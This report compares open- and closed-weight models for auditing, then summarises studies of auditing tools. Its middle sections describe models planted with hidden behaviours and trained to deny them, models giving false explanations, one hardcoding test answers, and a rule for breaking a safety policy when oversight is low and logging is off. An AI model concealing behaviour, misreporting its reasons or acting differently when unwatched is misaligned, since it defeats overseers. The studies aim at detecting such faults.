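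Ai2 develops fully open models, so it has an interest in the argument, but a bigger problem is that its evidence comes from Olmo. Such studies can show a hospital that uses one of Alibaba's models what kinds of fault training data can cause, but not whether Alibaba's data caused them. Even a complete release would not include the hospital's own records.

### Structured access to closed models

An auditor can examine a closed model's weights, training data and code only if the developer agrees. In an arrangement called structured access, the developer gives selected outsiders deeper access under agreed conditions. Casper and colleagues describe several ways to do this while keeping the weights on the company's servers.

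The auditor could work remotely through an API that runs white-box procedures and returns the results. In one variant, the company supplies a mock model and mock data, the auditor uses them to write and debug tests, and the company runs those tests on the real model and data. Or the auditor could work on the company's premises. As an example of on-site inspection, Casper and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear sites. Contracts can require the auditor to keep information confidential, as they do for financial auditors, who see a great deal of sensitive information.

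It is hard to allow useful tests while keeping the weights secret, because some measurements of internal activity would let an auditor reconstruct the weights. A developer could therefore have good grounds for refusing a request, but it could also use security as an excuse. Casper and colleagues suggest a procedure for settling such disputes.

OpenAI already sells a limited form of this access through its fine-tuning service. Casper and colleagues cite the GPT-3.5 version as an example of outsiders running a procedure on a model's weights without seeing them. The service does not let customers study the model's internal mechanisms, and OpenAI is about to stop accepting new fine-tuning jobs.

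A legal duty would be harder to withdraw. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to undergo an independent audit every year. Cen and Alur add that the Act gives researchers special access to data and systems so that they can look for problems regulators have not considered. No auditor may serve the same company for more than ten years in a row, and fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover. But the Act does not impose the same duties on a company merely because it supplies a language model to employers.

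Elsewhere, access has depended on what companies choose to offer. Public information in early 2024 led Casper and colleagues to conclude that outside auditors of the leading closed models appeared to have had only black-box access, with limited documentation. In the 2025 Index, Wan and colleagues found that only two of the 13 companies, Amazon and IBM, disclosed whether they gave anyone specialised access and roughly how many people had it. Five named the outside parties they had contracted to evaluate risks. Readers of an audit therefore often cannot tell how much the auditor could see, so Casper and colleagues want every audit to state its access and methods.

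Even a willing developer's help makes an audit less independent. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, audited one of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic later wrote that it could have helped METR find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about how the audit worked. A developer's engineers know best how to push their model to its limits, but the more an auditor relies on them, the more influence the company has over the result.

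## The case that openness helps attackers more than repairers

A developer that gives outsiders limited access to a closed model can shut out anyone who abuses it, but it loses that option after an open release. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), many of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, argue that for some very capable models this means the risks of open release outweigh the benefits. They accept that openness had so far done more good than harm in software and in most of AI. But they argue that developers should, at least at first, keep private the weights of models that could help someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid.

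### Where outside help matters most

Seger and colleagues distinguish discrete bugs from complex safety problems. A discrete bug is self-contained and easy to fix once found, like a login fault that shows one customer another customer's conversations. Outsiders help to find such bugs, but a company can attract them by paying rewards, and its own engineers can make the repair.

Complex safety problems are harder to define. A model may have an ability its developer never planned, which nobody notices until months after release or which appears only after fine-tuning. Since nobody knows beforehand what to look for, it helps to have many people with different ideas and the freedom to change the weights. Seger and colleagues therefore think openness is most useful for these problems.

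They do not classify bias, but it looks more like a complex problem. A gap in pass rates between two groups of job applicants has no single location in the model, may appear only with certain instructions, and can change when an employer fine-tunes the model. If so, bias is one of the faults that openness helps with most, by their argument.

They also ask how much of this benefit a developer could get without publishing weights. One possibility is staged release, in which the developer offers larger and larger versions through its own service, watches how people use and misuse each one, and deals with the problems before offering the next. If it has to add many safeguards along the way, an open release would be dangerous, because users could remove the safeguards. But a developer that waits may lose customers to faster competitors.

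The developer could also give auditors privileged access before release, as OpenAI did when the Alignment Research Center tested GPT-4 for dangerous abilities. Auditors who need to fine-tune the model could get structured access or download the weights under agreed conditions.

Finally, a developer could pay the public to report safety problems. OpenAI tried this with ChatGPT and received more than 1,500 submissions for $20,000 worth of prizes, but they seemed to contain few problems that its own testers had missed. Perhaps those testers had been thorough. People who can only question a model may also tend to find the same problems, in which case the trial is weak evidence of what they would have found with access to the weights.

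### Five factors, for a software flaw and for a biased model

Seger and colleagues use five factors from *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, by Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), to judge whether publication helps attackers or defenders more. In 2019, OpenAI had delayed releasing the larger versions of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. Critics replied that openness improves security, as it often does when researchers publish software flaws. Shevlane and Dafoe thought the critics had applied this conclusion to AI without checking whether the conditions behind it still held.

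Bias in a model usually involves no attacker. For unintended harms, Shevlane and Dafoe suggest giving the attacker's role to users who are negligent or who care more about other goals. In the hiring example, this is an employer who installs a CV-scoring model without testing it. The defenders are the researchers, regulators and more careful employers who want to correct the model.

Publication matters less if both sides would have had the knowledge anyway. Software flaws are plentiful, so attackers can often find one themselves and may learn little from a public report. The careless employer does harm without knowing about the bias, and could have bought a closed model with the same fault, though some employers who would not have paid for a model may use a free one. Researchers can use paired CVs to detect the bias in a closed model, but they need the weights to look inside the model for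 the cause.

Attackers and repairers must also have the skill to use what is released. With a ready-made attack program, someone with very little skill can exploit a software flaw. Shevlane and Dafoe write that publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it. A biased model is easier to misapply than to fix, because running it takes much less skill than diagnosing or retraining it.

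The balance also depends on how many more people will work on a solution. When a researcher publishes a software flaw, the company that sells the program already has programmers to fix it, and volunteers may join in if the code is open. For a biased model, this favours openness, as long as some of the outsiders who could work on the weights actually do.

A flaw in an AI model may have no good fix. Programmers can often remove an ordinary software flaw completely within weeks, but Seger and colleagues doubt that anyone could remove all bias from a model's training data, and say it may be hard even to find the source of a fault. A partial repair of a bias still helps. If 370 of 1,000 applicants from one group pass screening, compared with 430 from another, a repair that raises the lower figure to 410 gets 40 more people's applications read. Partial safeguards help less against someone who wants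 to build a weapon, because that person has to get past them only once.

Then the fix has to reach everyone who uses the system. A company can repair its website for everyone at once, and many programs update themselves. At the other extreme, Shevlane and Dafoe describe a researcher who published a weakness in master-key systems in 2003. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks, one building at a time. Open-weight models are closer to the locks, since each employer has to replace its own copy. Tse and colleagues add that when many applications rely on the same few models, they share those models' biases, so a person rejected by one employer's model may do no better elsewhere. A popular closed model can spread a bias just as widely, but it is easier to correct.

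Seger and colleagues concede that many users of open-source software components never install the patches. They expect users of open models to be even less likely to update, because a safety update often removes something the user could do before. For instance, someone who wants an image generator to produce nudes has a reason to keep the version that does. An employer might likewise keep a biased version if the corrected one is worse at something the employer values.

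On these five factors, bias in an open model is harder to repair than a software flaw, but publishing the weights gives attackers little extra help in exploiting it. Deliberate misuse is just as hard to repair, and attackers gain a great deal from publication. In an example from Shevlane and Dafoe, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which no programmer can patch. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases.

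### Why the comparison with software breaks down

In *Can Open Be Too Open?*, Zingg and colleagues compare open-source software with fully open models, which are the most favourable case for openness. They work at ETH Zurich, which helped develop one such model, Apertus, so they have no obvious interest in belittling it.

The argument starts from the point that nobody can yet read a model's weights the way a programmer reads code. A fully open release also includes the training data, which people can read, but there is far too much of it to check closely, and someone could have hidden a fault in it.

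The second difference is that outsiders cannot confirm that a developer's published data produced its published weights. A user who distrusts a downloaded program can often rebuild it from the published code and compare the two files bit by bit. Retraining a large model is too expensive for almost everyone, and because training involves chance, the same data and code will almost certainly produce different weights. A researcher who blames a model's bias against some job applicants on a collection of texts in the published data therefore has to trust that the developer used that collection, and used nothing outside the published data. This is less of a problem for small models such as Olmicro, because a university can retrain one and see whether the same bias appears, even though the weights will differ.

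Models are also harder to repair than other software. Most software patches change a few lines of code, whereas light retraining of a model may leave a vulnerability in place or only hide it. Zingg and colleagues think a developer can be sure a vulnerability is gone only after retraining the model from scratch, which is too expensive to do after every discovery. Even then, the model may still produce something harmful, because it composes new text each time.

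Zingg and colleagues also point out that a person who ignores a software patch mainly endangers their own computer, whereas someone who uses a model to make a weapon endangers other people. Access to the weights makes safeguards easier to defeat, and some attacks developed on open models also work on closed ones. Developers can use the same discoveries to strengthen their models, and much of what researchers know about the weaknesses of closed models came from work on open ones. But because repairs are expensive and attackers can keep using the unrepaired model, Zingg and colleagues judge that openness currently helps attackers more.

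Tse and colleagues report that models resist later tampering much better when developers leave dangerous material out of the training data than when they add safeguards afterwards. This is not a complete defence, since a user can still give the model the missing information.

The argument about repair is weaker for ordinary errors and bias. Zingg and colleagues themselves note that light editing methods let anyone put corrected facts into a model within minutes, and that open models help research on reducing bias. A hospital that corrects a drug dose in its own copy of a model has to check that the correction works and has not damaged anything else. But the correction does not need to withstand an attack, because nobody at the hospital is trying to undo it.

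Zingg and colleagues stress that their conclusions depend on current tools. A better method of scanning training data for hidden faults would make open data more valuable. Attested training would too. In this method, protected hardware produces a signed record of the code and data used in a training run and the weights it produced. Anyone could then compare the record with the published files, but would have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the model's developer. So far, researchers have demonstrated this only for small models and for fine-tuning. Neither advance would make repairs cheaper or take old copies away from attackers.

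### What attackers could get anyway

Supporters of open models reply that attackers can already do much of this harm without them. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue that open models should be judged by their marginal risk, the harm they add to what people could do with existing technology. They examined research on misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found too little evidence to say how large that risk was. By the same standard, supporters need to show how many more faults get repaired because a model is open. Kapoor and colleagues call for research on the benefits as well as the risks.

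Since then, open models have become much more capable. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, compared the hacking abilities of open and closed models. It found that the open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models of February. On longer attacks against simulated networks, it matched a closed model from November 2025. Open models therefore trailed closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

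This partly supports the reply. A company that withholds its weights may only delay attackers until somebody else releases a similar model. But AISI regards the delay as time for defenders to prepare, and the developer of a closed model can monitor its users in the meantime. Attackers also cannot yet get the best abilities from an open release. The Decoder reported that AISI and its American counterpart later tested Kimi K3 and found it better at offensive hacking than GLM-5.2 but well behind the leading American models.

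The reply is also partly circular, because attackers can get capable open models only if developers keep releasing them. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should disregard the likelihood that another group will soon publish similar work, and ask what they would want the whole field to decide. Tse and colleagues warn that risk can grow substantially over a series of releases even if each one adds only a little.

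### Auditors and access on the developer's terms

Another reply is that the substitutes for openness depend on the companies that outsiders are supposed to check. Seger and colleagues admit that developers decide who audits their models and how, and could pick a "friendly" auditor. OpenAI writes that since GPT-4 it has supported independent evaluations before release, and that outside teams use their own methods, but OpenAI still sets the scope. According to Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models, the access that several companies have given outside evaluators is voluntary.

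Several proposals would strengthen auditing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for outside auditors with deep, secure access to companies' unpublished information. A proposed law, the FRONTIER Act, would have outside experts judge whether companies' safety frameworks work, and a commentary in Fortune (2026) welcomed it for creating a market in independent verification. A market may not be enough if developers choose among the verifiers. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* instead proposes compulsory liability insurance, so that whoever assesses the risk stands to lose money by underestimating it.

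These proposals would do less about bias. The outside experts under the FRONTIER Act would consider catastrophic risks, which do not include unfair scoring of CVs. Insurers respond to claims, and rejected applicants rarely learn enough to make one.

Companies have also given outsiders less access than the alternatives to open release require. In 2023, Seger and colleagues cited OpenAI's fine-tuning service as a way for outsiders to study complex problems without having the weights. They warned that companies might restrict such services, and OpenAI is about to close its own to new jobs. Auditors also appeared to have only black-box access when Casper and colleagues studied the question. Openness looks better when it is compared, as it fairly should be, with the access companies actually provide, but so would a law requiring companies to give auditors more access.

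### Tiered release

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, propose a middle course in which the more dangerous a model could be, the more evidence of safety its developer should need before releasing it openly.

Under their scheme, most models would remain free for anyone to download. If a model exceeded a defined safety threshold but was clearly useful to science, only researchers with verified credentials could download it, much as UK Biobank gives approved researchers access to medical data. Other people could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that does not give them its weights. If no form of release were safe, the developer would not release the model.

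Z.AI took a similar approach when it released GLM-5.3, according to Tse and colleagues, three of whom work for the company. Selected security partners tested the model in controlled settings, other users then got access through a service, and Z.AI published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This gives a developer time to correct faults while it still controls every copy, but once the weights are out, it has no more control than after an ordinary open release.

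Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that verification and sandboxes need money and staff, and that as models improve, most of the world may have no access to the best ones. Their scheme also depends on thresholds that did not exist when they wrote. They want government safety institutes to develop these thresholds and coordinate them internationally, because one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to publish.

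Restricted downloads can leak, too. Meta at first gave the weights of its original LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but within about a week the weights were circulating publicly, as Seger and colleagues recount. Sandboxes reduce that danger by keeping the weights with the developer, but they may also prevent researchers from examining the model in the ways they wanted the weights for.

The thresholds concern dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks, so a model that scored CVs unfairly would normally stay in the open tier, where researchers could still download it and look for the bias. The restrictions would fall on the most capable models, which are also the most likely to have the complex problems that Seger and colleagues think a large and varied group of outsiders is best placed to find.

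## Does looking inside a model reveal faults that questioning it misses?

White-box access allows many more auditing techniques, as Casper and colleagues' list shows, but these are useful only if they find faults. Researchers test this by planting a fault in a model and checking which auditors discover it. They call the altered model a model organism. Because they know what they planted, they can score every answer. The auditor is usually another AI system, which makes it practical to repeat an audit thousands of times.

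### Tools for reading and changing internal activity

While a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The activations change with every input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends.

A model normally turns only its last layer's activations into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens applies the same conversion to an earlier layer's activations and lists the most likely tokens, as *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains. When a CV-scoring model processes an applicant's name, for instance, the list might include a nationality that the CV never mentions.

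A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks activations down into simpler parts. Researchers train it to rebuild a list of activations h as a sum, h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where each d is a fixed pattern, or "feature", and each f is that feature's strength. For any one token, nearly all the strengths are zero. A language model then labels each feature based on texts in which that feature is strong, and the auditor reads the labels of the strongest features.

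A steering vector changes the activations. The auditor records them on two contrasting texts, such as an honest and a dishonest answer, and subtracts one set from the other to get a vector v. While the model answers a new question, the auditor replaces h with h + αv, where α sets the strength, and compares the result with the normal answer. (Researchers also use steering to remove bias from a model.)

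Gradient attribution uses gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input, to estimate how much each part of the input affects the output. A large gradient for the applicant's name would suggest that the name affects the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no". The logit lens and the sparse autoencoder can show that a model represents the applicant's nationality, but not that this difference depends on it.

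Some newer tools describe activations in sentences. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and a natural language autoencoder describes them without needing a question.

### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared white-box tools with several kinds of questioning. They fine-tuned copies of Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations, flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. None of the 14 is a demographic bias. The closest is giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic while treating everyone else normally.

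The researchers planted each behaviour in one of two ways, by training a model on conversations that demonstrated it or on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. One method used only examples of answers that did not reveal the behaviour, and the other also penalised answers that revealed it. Using all four combinations of training for each of the fourteen behaviours produced 56 models.

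The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model it was investigating and set that model's general instructions, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to list ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if another language model judged any of the ten correct. Each configuration had 16 runs per model, or 896 in total. Sheshadri and colleagues later found an error in some of their training data, retrained the affected models and repeated all the experiments.

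Three of the extra tools are unusual ways of questioning a model. In prefilling, the investigator writes the first words of the model's reply, and the model must continue from there. In user sampling, the model writes the *user's* next message. In text completion, the model continues text that is not laid out as a conversation. Each tool had a basic version, for which the investigator wrote its own prompts, and an assisted version, for which a helper model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time.

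| Tool added to ordinary chat | Uses internal activity? | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Basic prefilling, user sampling or text completion | No | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations held by Petri, an automated testing agent | No | 30.9% |
| Assisted prefilling | No | 51.6% |
| Assisted user sampling | No | 53.2% |
| Assisted text completion | No | 58.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

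The other four white-box configurations used the logit lens, sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and a second kind of steering. None matched the assisted black-box tools overall.

Whether white-box tools helped depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the model. On models trained on documents and not penalised for admissions, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the equivalent models trained on conversations, the rate stayed at about 34%. On models that had been penalised for admissions, the investigator's success rate was three to four percentage points lower with white-box tools than with chat alone.

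The 58% for assisted text completion needs similar caution. The tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents about their own behaviour, probably because these models tend to produce similar documents when they continue raw text. It helped much less on models trained on conversations. On the hardest group, which was trained on conversations and penalised for admitting their behaviour, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

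One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a user discussed specific legislation. Using chat alone, the investigator discovered this in one of 16 runs. A sparse autoencoder raised the count to eight by listing features about regulation and criticism of government, which prompted the investigator to ask about policy. With activation oracles the count was 14, and with assisted prefilling it was 15.

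No white-box tool helped with the model that favoured Anthropic's researchers. Assisted user sampling, in which the model writes the user's messages, exposed the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. These simulated users repeatedly said they worked at Anthropic, so the investigator claimed to work at different companies and compared the answers.

### The tool-to-agent gap

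Sheshadri and colleagues noticed that some tools produced good evidence but didn't help the investigator reach the right answer. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations for it.

Basic text completion was a useful tool, but the investigator never used it in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When the investigator could prefill the model's response, it often supplied an opening that the model would probably have written anyway.

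Noisy tools also misled the investigator. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they did not have, and the investigator pursued these instead of asking its own questions.

The investigator could also fail to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that just returned the answers the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder listed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a strong clue, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. It made a similar mistake with black-box evidence. Petri's summaries described a model that grew steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation, and the investigator mistook this for flattery.

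The success rates therefore depend on both the tool and the investigator using it. A more capable investigator might get more out of the same activations, and Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as AI agents improve. They also cite two earlier experiments with human teams. In one, three of four teams discovered a planted objective. In the other, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

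### Pando and a small decision rule

AuditBench leaves open whether an auditor can learn anything from white-box tools that questioning the model would not reveal. To test this, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, trained 720 copies of a small open-weight model, Google's Gemma 2 2B, to make yes-or-no decisions according to hidden rules. The models were given ten facts for each decision, and each rule used between one and four of them.

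In one scenario, the model decides whether to break a safety policy. Suppose it receives this case:

| Fact | Value | Used by the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Level of oversight | Low | Yes |
| Logging | Off | Yes |
| Estimated risk | 90 out of 100 | Yes |
| User's authorisation | Unauthorised | No |
| User's trust score | 22 out of 100 | No |
| Complexity of the request | 85 out of 100 | No |
| Four other facts | Various | No |

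The rule returns yes if oversight is low, logging is off and the risk is above 70. Each of these three checks has two possible results, so the rule assigns an answer to each of eight combinations.

An auditor who sees only this case and the answer "yes" cannot tell whether the model was responding to the lack of oversight or to the untrustworthy user. More cases help, but there are 120 ways to choose three facts out of ten. If the eight true-or-false combinations of three facts are equally common, ten random cases will miss about two of them on average, since 8 × (7/8)¹⁰ ≈ 2.1.

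Zhong and colleagues trained a third of the models to explain their decisions truthfully. In this case, the truthful explanation is that oversight was low, logging was off and the risk was above 70. They trained another third to give confident but false explanations, such as that the user lacked authorisation and had a low trust score. The rest were not trained to explain their decisions.

Every auditor saw the same ten random cases and the audited model's answers. Some also saw the model's explanation, which the researchers obtained by starting its reply with "yes, because" or "no, because". Others saw the output of one white-box tool. For each auditor, one language model worked out a rule from this material and another applied it to 90 new cases. The table gives the percentage of the audited model's decisions that the auditors predicted correctly.

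| What the auditor had | No training in explaining | Truthful explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten answers only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Answers and the model's explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Answers and gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Answers and relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Answers and the logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Answers and sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |

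When models explained themselves truthfully, no white-box tool did better than reading the explanation. When they did not, gradient methods raised the auditor's score by roughly three to five points over using the ten answers alone. Relevance patching, a more elaborate version of ordinary gradients, did best. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders did not reliably help.

Gradients help because they track which facts affect the decision. In the example, the gradient should be large for oversight, logging and risk, and close to zero for the user's trust score. Zhong and colleagues checked what the tools' scores depended on in 80 of the models. Whether the rule used a fact accounted for more than half of the variation in relevance-patching scores, but only about 2% in logit lens scores. The logit lens scores depended mostly on which fact it was, whether or not the model used it.

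An auditor can know which facts matter to a model without knowing the rule it applies to them. For models not trained to explain themselves, relevance patching helped the auditor identify the relevant facts, raising its score by 16.8 points on a measure that counts both missed facts and wrongly included ones. The auditor's predictions improved by only 4.7 points, because a gradient does not show that the cut-off for risk is 70.

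### The elicitation confounder

If a model would have stated its rule when asked, an auditor's white-box tool gets credit for finding what a question could have revealed. Zhong and colleagues call this the elicitation confounder, and they put a limit on how much a tool can add beyond questioning.

Let D be the ten cases with their answers, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new case, and Y the model's decision on it. Let Acc\*(D, V) be the accuracy of the best possible prediction from D and V, and Acc\*(D, V, W) the accuracy of the best prediction when W is available too. Then

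0 ≤ Acc\*(D, V, W) − Acc\*(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

The term I(Y; W | D, V, X) is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much information W adds about the decision for someone who already has the answers, the explanation and the new case. If the tool only repeats the explanation, this term is zero, and so is the possible gain. If it is 0.02 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), the gain cannot exceed √0.01, or ten percentage points. A real auditor may gain less, or even do worse, because of the tool-to-agent gap.

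The possible gain also depends on how many answers the auditor already has. With three cases instead of ten, relevance patching led by about ten points when explanations were absent or false, and its lead shrank as the number of cases rose towards 50. Pando's auditors also could not choose their cases, whereas a researcher running the paired test of CVs can. The researcher can therefore measure the name's influence from the model's answers, much as a gradient estimates it from the model's internals.

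In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), Liu and Yang let an AI auditor choose its own questions in this way. They trained eight models to predict outcomes for stroke patients and planted a flaw in each of 24 copies, for example by making the model underestimate the risk for one group of patients. The auditor could see only predictions, yet it found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. Giving it the weights of two unaltered networks hardly made its descriptions of them more accurate. In Liu and Yang's earlier study, *Computation, not weight access* (2026), language models audited simulated clinical networks as well without the weights as with them.

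These were small prediction models with a fixed list of inputs (25 in the stroke models), so an auditor could vary each one. A language model accepts any text, so nobody can try every sentence that might set off a fault. The stroke auditor also reported many other problems, 60% of which failed Liu and Yang's check, mostly because the effects were too small. Someone would have to sort through a list like that before acting on it.

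### Planted bias in clinical models

Of these experiments, the one by Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) in *How to Train Your Model Organism* is the closest to an audit for demographic bias. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to show one of three biases when answering medical questions. Some models tended to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis if the patient was a woman, some to recommend aggressive treatment if the patient was young, and some to choose low doses if the patient was Asian. An AI auditor then examined 163 of these models. It was told that each might be biased, but not how, and it started with ten examples of the model's answers. Another model scored each of the auditor's conclusions from 1 to 5.

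The auditor could always question the model and read the reasoning it wrote before answering. The auditor could also have one of three white-box tools: honesty steering, a sparse autoencoder, or the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens that corrects for differences between layers.

All three tools helped the auditor uncover the racial bias. On one question about the right dose for a 35-year-old Asian man, the Jacobian lens listed "Asians" and "ethnicity" along with "dosage", "minimal" and "smaller". The auditor cited these words and correctly reported underdosing. The auditor's average score for that model rose from 3.44 without the lens to 4.44 with it.

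White-box tools tended to hinder the search for the age bias, and honesty steering lowered the average score by 0.21. In one case, a question said that a patient had started taking valproic acid, but the steered answer mentioned lithium instead. The auditor spent a whole run investigating whether the model wrongly prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder. It never tested whether the patient's age affected this model's answers, and its average score fell from 3.11 to 1.00.

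Auditors would most like help with biases that do not show in a model's stated reasoning, but the results are discouraging. When the models gave the biased answer, their written reasoning used the patient's race in 79% of cases but the patient's age in only 9%. The white-box tools helped with the race bias, which was the easiest to find by reading, but not with the age bias, which was the hardest. However, the auditor without white-box tools used an average of only 3.4 of its 15 permitted turns, so a more persistent auditor might have found more by asking further questions.

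Wang and colleagues also point out that Pando's training had left many of its models less able to hold a conversation or reason normally. They retrained 80 of the models by a gentler method and found that the logit lens improved most on those whose general abilities recovered most. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the logit lens did badly in Pando partly because the training had damaged the models.

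### Planted faults and natural ones

Auditors of real models look for faults that nobody put there on purpose, which may be harder to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used different methods to plant the same harmless habits, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models. They adjusted the training so that the different versions showed a given habit about equally often. Activation oracles identified the habit 41.1% of the time in models trained on it directly and 16.3% of the time in models that learned it from another model's answers. They identified it 10.8% of the time when the researchers worked it into a stage of the model's original training, which is probably closer to how a natural fault arises.

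The tools also generally did best when Szablewski and colleagues compared a model's activations with those of a version that lacked the habit. An employer that has fine-tuned an open-weight model on its own hiring decisions can make this comparison, because it can download the original. If the developer's training caused the bias, there may be no unbiased version to compare with.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied faults that arose naturally. Their system runs a model on many real prompts, picks out unexpected behaviour, and edits the prompt to find the cause. For example, Google's Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a short piece of code in 26 of 30 replies when the code's inputs were named "max" and "min". When the system renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30 replies. Each investigation costs $1 to $2 and needs only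 black-box access.

Karvonen and colleagues then asked an AI agent to predict whether particular edits would change a model's behaviour. Activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders did not improve its predictions, although such tools had helped in earlier tests with planted faults. Their explanation is that a planted fault often appears in the activations as something absent from the prompt, such as a secret word, whereas the cause of a natural fault is usually in the prompt. The tool therefore lists that cause among many other things the model has read, without connecting it to the behaviour.

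This test favours questioning in some respects. It includes only behaviour that a change to the prompt can explain, and the agent could read activations but not alter them. The test is weaker evidence about faults that no simple edit to the prompt exposes.

Methods that change the model may do better. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 models contain information about sensitive topics that they were trained to withhold. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), the most effective ways to extract it were prefilling, showing the model example answers first, and fine-tuning it to be honest, the only one of the three that changes the weights.

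*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes another such method. The researchers fine-tuned a limited number of a model's weights on a small set of examples, which brought out hidden behaviours without their knowing what normally triggers them. This would be useful for finding rare faults, because someone who can only question the model has to guess the trigger. The researchers have not yet compared the method with other auditing methods.

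In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) made tools for reading a model's internals more useful in auditing tasks and reduced the number of false claims these tools produce.

### Controls that a closed service may not offer

AuditBench's results seem to favour questioning a model over looking inside it. Anyone can question a closed model, but the three best tools need more control over the input than an ordinary chat service gives. Audits succeeded in 35.5% of runs in the basic chat setting, which Sheshadri and colleagues describe as similar to what most services provide to programmers.

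Prefilling requires a service that lets the customer write the start of the model's reply. User sampling and text completion require control over the hidden markers that show where each speaker's turn begins, which a chat service normally inserts itself. A developer could allow all three without releasing any weights, but anyone running an open-weight model can already use them because they control all the text that goes into it. In practice, open weights can therefore make black-box testing more effective.

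Outsiders also needed open weights to run these experiments. Sheshadri and colleagues fine-tuned Llama, and Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma. Both groups published the altered models so that others could test new tools on them. For their most realistic test, Szablewski and colleagues also needed the training data, because they had to rerun a stage of a model's original training with some of the examples changed. They used Ai2's OLMo 2, whose training data is public.

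## Can internal access remove bias that prompting cannot? A hiring experiment

An employer that finds its CV-screening model biased will probably try the easiest fix first and tell the model not to discriminate. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) compared such instructions with a method that edits the model's internal activity as it processes each CV. They studied bias that was already present, whereas in most audit experiments researchers plant the bias themselves.

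### Instructions that stopped working

Karvonen and Marks took 120 real CVs from information technology and dropped nine very long ones. They added names and pronouns to the rest to signal a Black or White man or woman, so the same CV could belong to "Tamika Williams (She/her)" or "Todd Baker (He/him)". The model decided whether to interview each candidate, and the researchers measured bias as the difference in interview rates between versions of the same CVs.

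The experiment covered closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and four open-weight ones: Mistral Small 24B, Google's Gemma 2 27B and two sizes of Gemma 3. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias. The shortest was a reminder that discrimination is illegal. Another warned against both favouring and disfavouring historically disadvantaged groups. When the prompt gave few other details about the job, the instructions seemed to work, and the gaps in the open-weight models stayed below two points.

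Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a passage about the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the race gap for Mistral Small rose from 2 points to 11, and GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet had gaps of 6 to 9 points. The largest gap in any setting was 12 points when averaged over the four instructions, and 15 points for a single combination of model, company and instruction.

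The gaps favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. They were about as large after the researchers deleted a possible cause, the passages in Meta's text that praise a variety of backgrounds.

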